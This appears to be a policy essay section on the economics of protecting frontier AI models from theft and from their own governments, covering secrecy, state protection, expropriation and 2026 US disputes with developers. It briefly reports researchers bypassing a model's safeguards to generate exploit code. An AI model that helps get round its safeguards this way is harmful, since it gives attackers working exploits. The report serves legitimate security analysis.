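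In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had isolated testing, restricted network access and strengthened protection of the weights. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company then released Astra to the public on 3 September but initially reserved its most advanced hacking abilities for selected testers. Fortune (2026) reports that these testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

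OpenAI paid for stronger protection and still released the model. This makes sense if most of the cost is fixed, because each additional customer helps recover it.

Fear of theft did play a part in the secrecy around cryptography in December. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and did not publish their methods. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal it. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has disputed reports that it requested a pause.

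Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two other cryptographic attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other targeted a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither affected any system in use, which is probably why the company was willing to publish them. The December findings were dangerous whether an attacker stole them or read them in a journal, so the reason for keeping them secret was the harm they could do. The secrecy may not last long, because if two companies could find such weaknesses independently, others probably can too.

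Nobody gave the cost of defence as the reason for any of these restrictions. This is only weak evidence that cost played no part, since a company is unlikely to admit that it couldn't afford to guard a model. Stronger evidence is that leading developers have accepted the risk of theft and kept selling access to their models, although by Anthropic's own account none of them meets the necessary security standard.

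A law that required SL5 for the most dangerous models would remove that option. Companies would then have to either meet a standard that is hard to combine with offering a model to the public or not sell the model, which would make the case for secrecy much stronger.

### Secrecy and patents in other industries

Companies in many industries choose between keeping an invention secret and patenting it, which means publishing the details in return for a temporary monopoly. In 2000 the economists Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh published the results of a 1994 survey of nearly 1,500 research laboratories at American manufacturers. On average, managers said secrecy had effectively protected about 51 per cent of their innovations, while patents had protected 35 per cent of new products and 23 per cent of new processes. In a 2014 review of such surveys, Bronwyn Hall and three colleagues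 found that most firms rated secrecy and being first to market above patents.

Training methods are processes, the kind of innovation that patents protected least well in the survey. A developer usually can't tell whether a rival is using its method inside a closed data centre, so it would struggle to enforce a patent. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, and by then the field may have moved on to better methods.

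But the manufacturers in these surveys kept their methods secret while selling the products they made with them. An AI company can do the same by selling answers through an interface. The surveys are therefore evidence that companies will hide their training methods, but provide little evidence about whether they will withhold finished models.

American trade-secret law gives companies a legal reason to spend something on defence, because it protects only information whose owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Courts don't require perfect security. In 1970, after photographers flew over an unfinished DuPont plant designed to make methanol by a secret process, a federal appeals court did not think the company should have had to put a roof over the site. In a 1991 case about drawings of printing-press parts, Judge Richard Posner weighed the benefits of tighter control against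 its drawbacks, including expense and the inconvenience to engineers and suppliers.

An AI company doesn't need SL5 to claim legal protection for its weights, but it would lose the claim if it published them. The law also allows reverse engineering, so the company may have little beyond its terms of service to rely on against a customer who works out a method from a model's answers.

### Pressures to release and disclose

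Commercial pressure has already loosened some restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when Anthropic updated its models in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that customers had complained about the number of refusals. Anthropic said its safeguards would now interrupt 85 per cent fewer medical and biology questions. Investors paying for growth are unlikely to be happy if a company's best product earns nothing.

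Secrecy can also make hiring more expensive, because many researchers want credit for their work. In a 2004 study of biologists choosing between job offers, the economist Scott Stern found that companies that let scientists publish could pay them less. If a ban on publishing raised pay by 20 per cent, the research site in the earlier estimate would spend an extra $0.7 billion a year, slightly more than the middle estimate for the extra cost of a secure building.

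Some laws require companies to disclose information about their models but not to release them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. They can leave trade secrets and sensitive security details out of what they publish, and they have to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

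The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to send regulators a safety report whenever they put one on the EU market. That creates a small incentive to keep a model internal. The EU's AI Act mostly regulates models on the market, although its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be covered.

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Audits would let outsiders examine models that the public can't use, but every auditor with access is another person a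 spy could bribe or deceive.

### What outsiders lose

When a company withholds a model, outsiders lose the use of it. Anthropic's first 50 or so Mythos partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within about two months. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need such tools eventually, but its programme included only about 200 organisations after expanding in June. Even if the programme had included every important software supplier, smaller users would still have had to wait for fixes.

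Outsiders also lose the chance to check the company's claims. Restricting access doesn't have to mean hiding the evidence, since Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos Preview even though it wasn't selling the model. But this was the first time it had done so. According to VandeHei, the US government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in a process he compares to a secret regulatory regime. He considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive, but people outside the process can't easily tell whether officials blocked the right models.

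A long period of secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge how quickly AI is improving. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. At that rate, after six months of secrecy the best internal models would be nearly three times as capable on those tasks as the best public ones.

In December, the secrecy around the encryption findings made the government's warnings hard to interpret. The NSA told organisations to replace vulnerable encryption quickly, while a separate government statement described the threat as neither immediate nor widespread. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and a US official reassured people that they didn't need to hoard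 food.

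## Does the cost of defence lead holders to seek a state's protection?

A company that withholds its best model from customers can still lose it to a foreign intelligence service. Its own government has spies, police and courts, and may be willing to use them to protect the company. Economic historians have thought more than AI researchers about what a government might want in return.

### Protection as something a state sells

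Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice, treated governments as enterprises that control violence and sell protection from it. His *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence* (1958) examines who keeps the profit. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, by the sociologist Charles Tilly, illustrates the model with a prince who can hold off foreign enemies and keep order at home for £50 million a year but collects £75 million in taxes. The remaining £25 million is what Lane called tribute. One of the prince's merchants pays £10 of the tax, while a foreign competitor pays £15 to his own prince.

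Suppose both merchants buy a cargo for £100 and sell it in the same port for £120, the lowest price that makes the trip worthwhile for the foreigner:

| | Home merchant | Foreign merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo | £100 | £100 |
| Protection | £10 | £15 |
| Sale price | £120 | £120 |
| Profit | £10 | £5 |

The home merchant's extra £5 is his protection rent. It comes from the gap between the two princes' charges, so he would lose it if the foreign prince cut his charge to £10. He would also lose it if home merchants could supply the whole port, because competition among them would push the price down to £115. A third of the £10 he pays is tribute, so if his prince charged only what protection costs, he would pay £6.67 and his rent would be £8.33. His prince could also raise the charge to £15 and take the whole rent, and the merchant would still find the trip worth making.

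Lane thought protection was a natural monopoly because two sellers in the same territory have to fight each other, which raises costs for both. A seller who overcharges is therefore less likely than in most markets to lose customers to a cheaper rival. Buyers can't easily refuse either, so Lane called protection a forced sale, though he noted that taxpayers had sometimes escaped by smuggling or running away. He reserved "plunder" for charges so heavy that the payer could not keep paying and keep producing.

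Konrad and Skaperdas (2006) show in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* how a protector can leave people worse off than bandits did. In their example, a peasant divides his effort between growing food and guarding it from bandits. If he spends a share x of his effort on guarding, he keeps a share x of his crop, which leaves him with x(1 − x) of what he could have grown in a safe world. His best choice is to spend half his effort on guarding, which leaves him with a quarter.

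A ruler then hires enough guards to stop the bandits completely. The guards also collect the ruler's taxes, and they are better at taking crops than the bandits were, so a peasant who spends a share x of his effort on resisting them keeps only x² of his crop. His best choice is to spend two-thirds of his effort on resisting, which leaves him with 4/27, or about 15 per cent, of what he could grow if he only farmed. This makes him about 40 per cent poorer than he was under the bandits. If the ruler were only as good at taking crops as the bandits, the peasant would be as well off as before, and the ruler would keep the whole gain from better security. The result assumes that the ruler cannot commit to taking less.

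More rulers wouldn't help the peasants in this model, because rulers compete by hiring warriors to fight over territory rather than by cutting taxes. Pietri, Tazdaït and Vahabi (2013), in *Empire-building and Price competition*, relay two conditions for competition on price, that subjects can move and that rulers can commit to the taxes and services they announce. Long-distance merchants came closer to meeting these conditions than peasants did, and Venice kept its charges low to give its merchants an advantage. When Portuguese ships found a way round Africa that avoided the Egyptian sultan's heavy fees, the Venetian banker Gerolamo Priuli expected cheap Portuguese spices to ruin Venice. But the Portuguese king tried to close the old route by force and sold at higher prices than the Venetians had charged, so he kept the saving on protection.

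An AI developer can move more easily than a peasant but less easily than a merchant. It can choose which country to build its next data centre in, but it can't move a running one, and many of its staff wouldn't follow it abroad. Its bargaining power with a protecting state is therefore greatest before it builds, and falls as more of its buildings and staff come to depend on that state.

Tilly also distinguishes protectors from racketeers by whether they control the danger they charge people to avoid. The US government doesn't control Chinese espionage, so its help against foreign spies counts as protection. But a developer may also cooperate with the government in the hope of avoiding its orders, like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June, and that part of the bargain looks more like a racket.

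### What a company can't supply for itself

Companies have started by hiring people who used to work for the state. Drawing on a Financial Times report, Constantin (2026) writes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI's board includes a retired general who ran the National Security Agency. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees, and has set up a national security advisory council that includes a former CIA deputy director.

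These people keep their skills and contacts but lose their legal powers. A former FBI agent can't get a search warrant or look up a suspect in the bureau's current files. Private guards also depend on the state to keep them honest. Skaperdas observes that if the security company Brinks and its employees didn't face lawsuits and jail, only social norms would stop them from extorting their clients.

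Vetting is the clearest gap, since even Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that their five-tier scheme can replace government clearances. A company can interview an applicant's referees, but it can't search intelligence records for the applicant's foreign contacts, and American law stops most private employers from requiring a lie-detector test. Anthropic said in the papers for its stock-market listing that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and that it expected more to try. RAND's two highest levels for protecting insights call for vetting to government standards, and Nevo wants federal agencies to design the screening. He thinks this may require changes to employment law, and cites the nuclear industry's rules as a precedent.

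Government vetting can also fail, as it did with Edward Snowden, who held a clearance when he copied the NSA's files in 2013. Anne Neuberger, the agency's chief risk officer after the leaks, describes its response in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The NSA began to treat every insider as a possible risk, watch for unusual behaviour and require two people to approve risky tasks. A company can adopt most of these measures without a government's help.

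Classified threat reports may be worth more to a company than hiring former spies. Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official who rated OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3, argues that both would benefit from such reports and from the government's specialised expertise, according to Mehta. The contest model gives an idea of the reports' value. A company that would lose $10 billion from a theft, and has to guard five routes against a thief who would gain $2 billion, ends up about $7.5 billion worse off, counting its security spending and expected loss. Reliable warning of which route the thief would take would cut that to about $3.1 billion. The warnings would therefore be worth about $4.4 billion, far more than a company would pay a few former spies.

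Real warnings would be much less reliable. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Security teams also can't use warnings they aren't cleared to read, which is why Nevo wants faster clearances for key industry staff.

He also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter as an exercise, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and logins like those a rogue employee would have. Commercial testers can't copy some of these techniques. The three agencies, as well as the company, would learn where the company's defences are weak.

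Finally, only a state can punish a thief. American law forbids a company to break into a foreign server to delete its stolen files, and no company can impose sanctions like those the United States imposed on five Chinese entities after the Ding case. Punishment also discourages further thefts, including thefts from companies that did nothing to help.

### The arrangements on offer

| Arrangement | What the developer gets | What it gives up | Status in late 2026 |
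|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring former officials | Skills and contacts | Salaries | In use |
| Sharing threat information | Warnings | Details of its own incidents | Public advisories exist; Nevo's dedicated AI programme is a proposal |
| Testing by CAISI | Expert checks of a model | Early access to the model | Agreements date from 2024 |
| Attack exercises by state agencies | A realistic test of its security | Knowledge of its weak points | Proposal |
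| Pilot secure sites | Somewhere to run a few models | Some control over access | Proposal |
| Government-owned SL5 sites | Guards, counterintelligence and a shielded building | Control of the building | Proposal |

*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the distillation warning of September 2026, which shows what shared information can add. Anthropic could count the queries that Moonshot sent to Claude, but only someone with information from several companies could tell that Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models.

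The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI mainly tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, which does little to stop anyone stealing the weights. Nevo would expand CAISI's role to include test facilities for attacks on AI hardware and advice on controlling access to weights.

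Nevo's pilot sites would run models but not train large new ones. Besides doing government work, they could take in a model whose importance became clear only after training. The Defense Department or the Department of Energy would then lead construction of the full-scale sites, with the military involved in physical security and the intelligence agencies in counterintelligence. Only vetted people needed to run the site could enter, so a developer might have to ask permission to send engineers to its own model.

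### The 30-day window

The government has so far asked for early access to models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to design a voluntary framework for it. The process works roughly like this:

1. Officials use classified tests to measure a model's hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
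2. A developer can ask whether its model meets the threshold. The director of the NSA has the final say.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The law firm Pillsbury notes that access comes with protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Some summaries say the 30 days come before public release, but BGR and Pillsbury say they come before release to trusted partners, so ordinary customers could wait longer.

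Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the order rules out any mandatory licence. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* argues that taking part may still be close to compulsory, because a developer that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. This argument has become more convincing since June, because the government showed within two weeks that it could take a model offline by other means.

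Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

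The cost of the review window depends on when it opens. In the earlier example, a model earned an extra $200 million a month during a six-month lead. A 30-day wait would cost its owner up to $200 million, a sixth of the lead's value, and the 90 days in the May draft would have cost half. But companies already test new models for weeks before outsiders see them. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before giving the model to partners, so a 30-day review could have run alongside its own tests without causing a delay.

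The risk of theft during the review is harder to judge and depends on how officials get access to the model. If they send questions to a model that stays on the company's servers, the review adds a few dozen users. Giving them a copy of the weights would create another site from which the weights could be stolen, and hackers have reportedly broken into several US agencies' networks this year.

None of these terms clearly gives a developer any protection for its own buildings. The government learns early what a model can do, and the developer gets some say in who sees it next and perhaps some goodwill. A developer that wanted counterintelligence help in return for access would have to negotiate that separately.

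### Why the state's help might be a bargain

Taxpayers have already paid for the NSA and the FBI, so warning one more company costs very little. A developer that tried to build its own counterintelligence service would pay its full cost and still lack those agencies' legal powers.

State help could also earn a developer a protection rent, which is the advantage of paying less for security than a rival does. The middle estimate for protecting a one-gigawatt research site was $4 billion a year. If the government cleared staff quickly and waived some building rules, the developer might save the $0.46 billion a year lost by opening late and cut the research slowdown from 20 to 11 per cent, worth another $1.1 billion. It would then have an advantage of about $1.5 billion a year over a foreign rival that had to pay for the same security alone. It would gain no advantage over American rivals that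 received the same help, and competition among them would pass much of the saving on to customers, as it did in the port.

Government pressure might even suit the companies, because a rule binding all of them would remove the fear of falling behind a less careful rival. Neuberger, who later served as a deputy national security adviser, said the developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

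The companies have shown some sign of interest in state protection. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing to a draft that says government involvement may prove necessary. But the companies' main public steps have been to hire staff and build their own defences, and the request for early access came from the government. If cost is leading them to seek the state's protection, it has had little effect so far.

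### What it might cost

Foreign staff are the most obvious problem, since many of them couldn't get a US clearance. AI Frontiers cites a count in which nearly half of the world's top AI researchers came from China. The count is worldwide and based on where people took their first degree, so it is weak evidence about the staff of any one American company.

Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5's strictest rules would affect only small groups, because most work at an AI company doesn't need direct access to the full weights. Consider a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, 400 of whom couldn't get a clearance. If only the 50 people who handle the weights needed one, about 20 would have to change jobs. If everyone who knows an important training method needed one, it could be all 400. Government vetting would therefore cause fairly little disruption if used to protect weights, but could be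 ruinous if used to protect ideas.

Foreign customers may object as well. A bank in Frankfurt might not want to rely on a model that the NSA examines first, or on a company that has to ask the US government which partners may use it. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the review could delay customers' access to new abilities. A developer that earned $24 billion a year from a customer site, a third of it from abroad, would lose $1.6 billion a year if a fifth of its foreign business left and domestic customers did not take up the spare chips. That is slightly more than the whole protection rent in the example.

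A developer that accepts a state's protection can't know how much independence it will lose, because the government can change the terms. In Konrad and Skaperdas' model, the ruler does harm because nothing holds him to a lower charge, and a voluntary framework with secret terms also does little to bind a government. The window shrank from 90 days to 30 between drafts, and another order could lengthen it. By then, a developer might have had its staff cleared by the government and moved its best model into a government building.

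Lane expected a government that its citizens really controlled to keep both the costs of protection and tribute down. He expected officials who ran a government for themselves to keep costs high by paying themselves well. His work suggests that who runs the protection matters for AI companies too. A security agency that sets their rules but isn't harmed by slower research has little reason to keep the rules light, even if its officials are entirely honest.

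### Developers outside the United States

A developer in a smaller country has a harder choice. Much of the cost of a counterintelligence service that can counter a major power is fixed, so a country with one leading developer spends several times as much per company as a country with five. Similarly, in Konrad and Skaperdas's model, small self-governing groups of peasants can't survive next to larger predatory states, because each member has to spend too much on defence.

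Europe has dealt with this partly as a customer. On 1 June, the day before Trump signed the order, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). If the secret framework does restrict sharing with foreign governments, such agreements would depend on Washington.

The Chinese state already defends its AI developers. When the US agencies accused six of them of distillation, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, a form of protection that no company could buy. In exchange, developers may have to accept limits on their freedom. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets.

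A foreign developer could also move to the United States for better protection. It would then be subject to American orders, and most of the staff it brought couldn't get US security clearances.

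## Can the protecting state take the assets?

A government strong enough to protect a company's models from thieves is also strong enough to take them. It can promise not to, but the promise is most credible before the company has built anything, when the government still needs to attract the investment. Economists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain if the government could bind itself to that promise, but it has no easy way to do so.

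Fear that the government will take an asset can stop investment even if it never does. In the earlier example, a model cost $1 billion to train and gave its owner a lead worth $1.2 billion. If the owner expects a one-in-six chance that the government will take that lead on release day without paying, the expected return falls to $1 billion, which only covers the cost of training.

### How a bargain goes stale

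The economist Raymond Vernon gave the problem its best-known name, the "obsolescing bargain", in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A foreign company that might drill for oil can demand good terms, because the country needs its money and skills and the company can go elsewhere. Once the wells are flowing, the company has spent its money and can't move the wells, so the government can rewrite the terms.

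Venezuela did this in the Orinoco belt, where the oil is so thick that companies must process it before refineries can use it. In the 1990s the government offered foreign companies a 1 per cent royalty and a 34 per cent income tax, about half the usual rate for oil companies. Conoco, Mobil and others spent billions on wells and processing plants, which were running by 2004.

| Year | New terms | What the state took |
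|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Royalty rises to 16.7% | Income |
| 2006 | Royalty and extraction tax rise to 33.3%, and income tax to 50% from 2007 | Income |
| 2007 | State oil company must hold at least 60% of each project | Control |
| 2007 | State seizes the stakes of ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips, which refused | Title |

If $100 of oil cost $20 to produce, the owners kept about $52 under Venezuela's first terms and $23 under its 2007 terms, ignoring deductions for the original investment. Pumping still earned them more than stopping, so the government could keep raising its share. Chevron, Total, Statoil and BP accepted smaller stakes. ConocoPhillips went to arbitration and won more than $8 billion in 2019, 12 years after the seizure. By then, Venezuela had defaulted on its bonds.

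A data centre, like an oil well, is exposed to expropriation once it is built. A one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, of which about $0.6 billion is electricity and most of the rest is money the owner has already spent. If the site brings in nearly $24 billion a year, the government could take most of that and the owner would still do better to keep it running than to switch it off. The owner's main way to avoid this is to ship the chips abroad, which the government can forbid.

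### Why a state might hold back

Chips and models lose their value much faster than oil fields, which last for decades. If a government seized a $1 billion model, the model would be worth about $125 million two years later, and the government would need the same researchers to build the next one. Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that manufacturers whose technology kept changing did not lose bargaining power in the same way, because host countries still wanted what the companies would bring next.

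Suppose a developer pays its government $2 billion a year in taxes. Seizing everything the developer owns would be worth $10 billion to the government, but it would end those taxes, because nobody in the country would then train another frontier model. The government gains from the seizure only if it discounts the future by more than 20 per cent a year. Most governments are more patient than that, except in a war or a crisis, when they would also most want the models.

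In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that reputation alone can't restrain a ruler who needs money urgently. England's Stuart kings forced their subjects to lend them money, often repaid it late or not at all, and dismissed judges who opposed them. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and kings lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on that debt fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent by 1739.

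Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) doubt that the new institutions brought the rate down so directly, since it stayed high for decades and varied with how wars were going. If they are right, even good limits on a government take a long time to earn investors' trust, and an AI model would be obsolete long before then.

### Title, control and income

A government takes title when it becomes the owner, as Venezuela did in 2007. It takes control when the company still owns the asset but the government decides who may use it, and it takes income when it claims part of the proceeds. These legal categories are a poor guide to how much the owner loses. In the example with a six-month lead, a 15 per cent share of the income would cost the owner $180 million, and an 18-day ban on sales would cost about $120 million. A six-month ban would cost the whole $1.2 billion, although the company would still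 own every file.

The US government has recently taken small shares of both revenue and ownership in the chip industry. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The same month it took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, paying $8.9 billion, most of it from grants already promised to the company.

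### Legal routes in the United States

| Route | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Taking property under a statute | Acquire title | Fifth Amendment requires fair payment |
| Defense Production Act | Put its own orders ahead of other customers' | It must pay, and suppliers can insist on their usual terms |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Forbid an inventor to disclose an invention | In practice it catches patent applications |
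| Atomic Energy Act | Keep privately produced knowledge secret and license its use | Covers only nuclear matters |
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners receive a technology | Unclear whether using a model counts |

The Fifth Amendment protects owners best when the government takes title to their property. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about test data that a pesticide maker had given to regulators, that trade secrets count as property. But it also held that a company has no claim if it hands over data knowing the government may disclose them. An AI developer could weaken its case in the same way by sharing a model on loose terms. Owners who lose only control seldom receive compensation, since courts weigh the size of the loss against what investors could reasonably have expected.

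The Defense Production Act of 1950 was written for goods like steel and ammunition. Its regulations generally let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't meet the supplier's established terms of sale. It is untested whether a developer's ban on certain uses of its model counts as such a term, so it is unclear whether the act could force the developer to drop the ban.

About 6,000 secrecy orders are in force under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Act applies to patent applications, and AI developers rarely patent their best methods, so it does not cover most of those methods.

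The Atomic Energy Act shows how much control Congress can take over a technology. The 1946 version gave the government ownership of all fissile material and made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private scientist working alone. In 1954, Congress let companies own reactors under licence. Extending such control to AI would require a new law. Just Security, a legal analysis site, argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system for AI models if no statute supported it.

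Export controls are the quickest route because the rules already exist. The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and, according to Lawfare, without the usual public consultation. Commerce had already sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

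The first confrontation of 2026 was over how the military could use a model it already had. Since July 2025, Anthropic had held a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War). That autumn the department asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

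According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

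Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March. He relied on two laws meant to keep saboteurs out of government systems.

Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts disagreed:

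- On 27 August the district court in San Francisco ruled against the government under one law, finding that it had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The judge also struck down Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider boycott.
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that heavily restricted models might fail during a military operation.

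Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

The courts restrained the government, but slowly. A California judge had blocked the wider ban by early April. That same week, the Washington court declined to pause the designation it was reviewing, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The San Francisco judgment came 177 days after the designation, about as long as the six-month lead in the example. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

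The dispute also shows how little control a developer keeps once it hands over a working model. Anthropic couldn't see the department's questions to Claude, change the model or shut it down. Its two restrictions existed only in the contract. The company had spent 18 months passing the vetting for a Top Secret clearance, but that did not protect it when the relationship broke down.

Anthropic had some bargaining power, because the government wanted the next model. A day after the formal designation, a senior official emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos.

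### The June export order

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

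Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to produce code that exploits software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

The order's legal basis was weak. One of the rules it cited deals with military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see only answers, never the weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic "released" its technology. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce's best counterargument is that distillation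 can make access equivalent to a release.

No court had settled the question before the order ended. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce restored selected American organisations' access to Mythos three days later and withdrew the controls on 30 June.

In exchange for that withdrawal, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future releases. It also offered early access to new models and dedicated computing for joint research, which amounts to giving up a small share of its income in kind. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Its letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week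 government standoff*.

This is the commitment problem in writing. The government tied Anthropic's hands and left its own free.

### A request to pause, and a blocked sale in China

After June, a government request could have nearly the force of an order. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reported request to pause encryption research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The NSA disputes the report, and VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. If the reports are right, the government gained influence over a line of research without using any law or owing anyone compensation.

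The agency has tried formal powers before. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had tried to patent. Secrecy orders attract more attention than private requests, and the government withdrew this one after a public outcry.

China intervened more forcefully in the sale of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Its founders had moved the company from China to Singapore before Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving the country, and in April China's planning agency prohibited the sale. Moving the company had not put its founders out of China's reach. The travel warnings to Chinese AI researchers serve the same purpose as the exit bans,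 because a state has less need to seize a company's files if it can keep the people who made them in the country.

### What it costs to defend against your own government

Guards and encryption do little against the protecting state because the people who hold the keys have to obey the law. A company could split the key to its weights among staff in three countries, so that no single government could force them all to cooperate. That would protect the weights in storage, but they have to be decrypted to run the model, and the government where that happens can order the company to hand them over. Encryption also can't stop a government from banning sales.

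Lawyers and lobbyists cost much less than shielded buildings. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. If Anthropic's lawsuits cost $50 million, which is a high guess, that would still be a small fraction of the billions it says it lost. But this spending buys only a chance of a remedy, which may come after the model is out of date.

Building in several countries protects chips better than weights. Suppose a company has one site in each of three countries, and each government has an independent 2 per cent chance of seizing its site in a given year. The chance of losing every site is one in 125,000, compared with one in 50 for a company with a single site. But the chance that at least one government seizes a site, and any weights on it, rises from 2 to nearly 6 per cent. Sites abroad would not have helped in June, because the order bound an American company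 wherever its users were.

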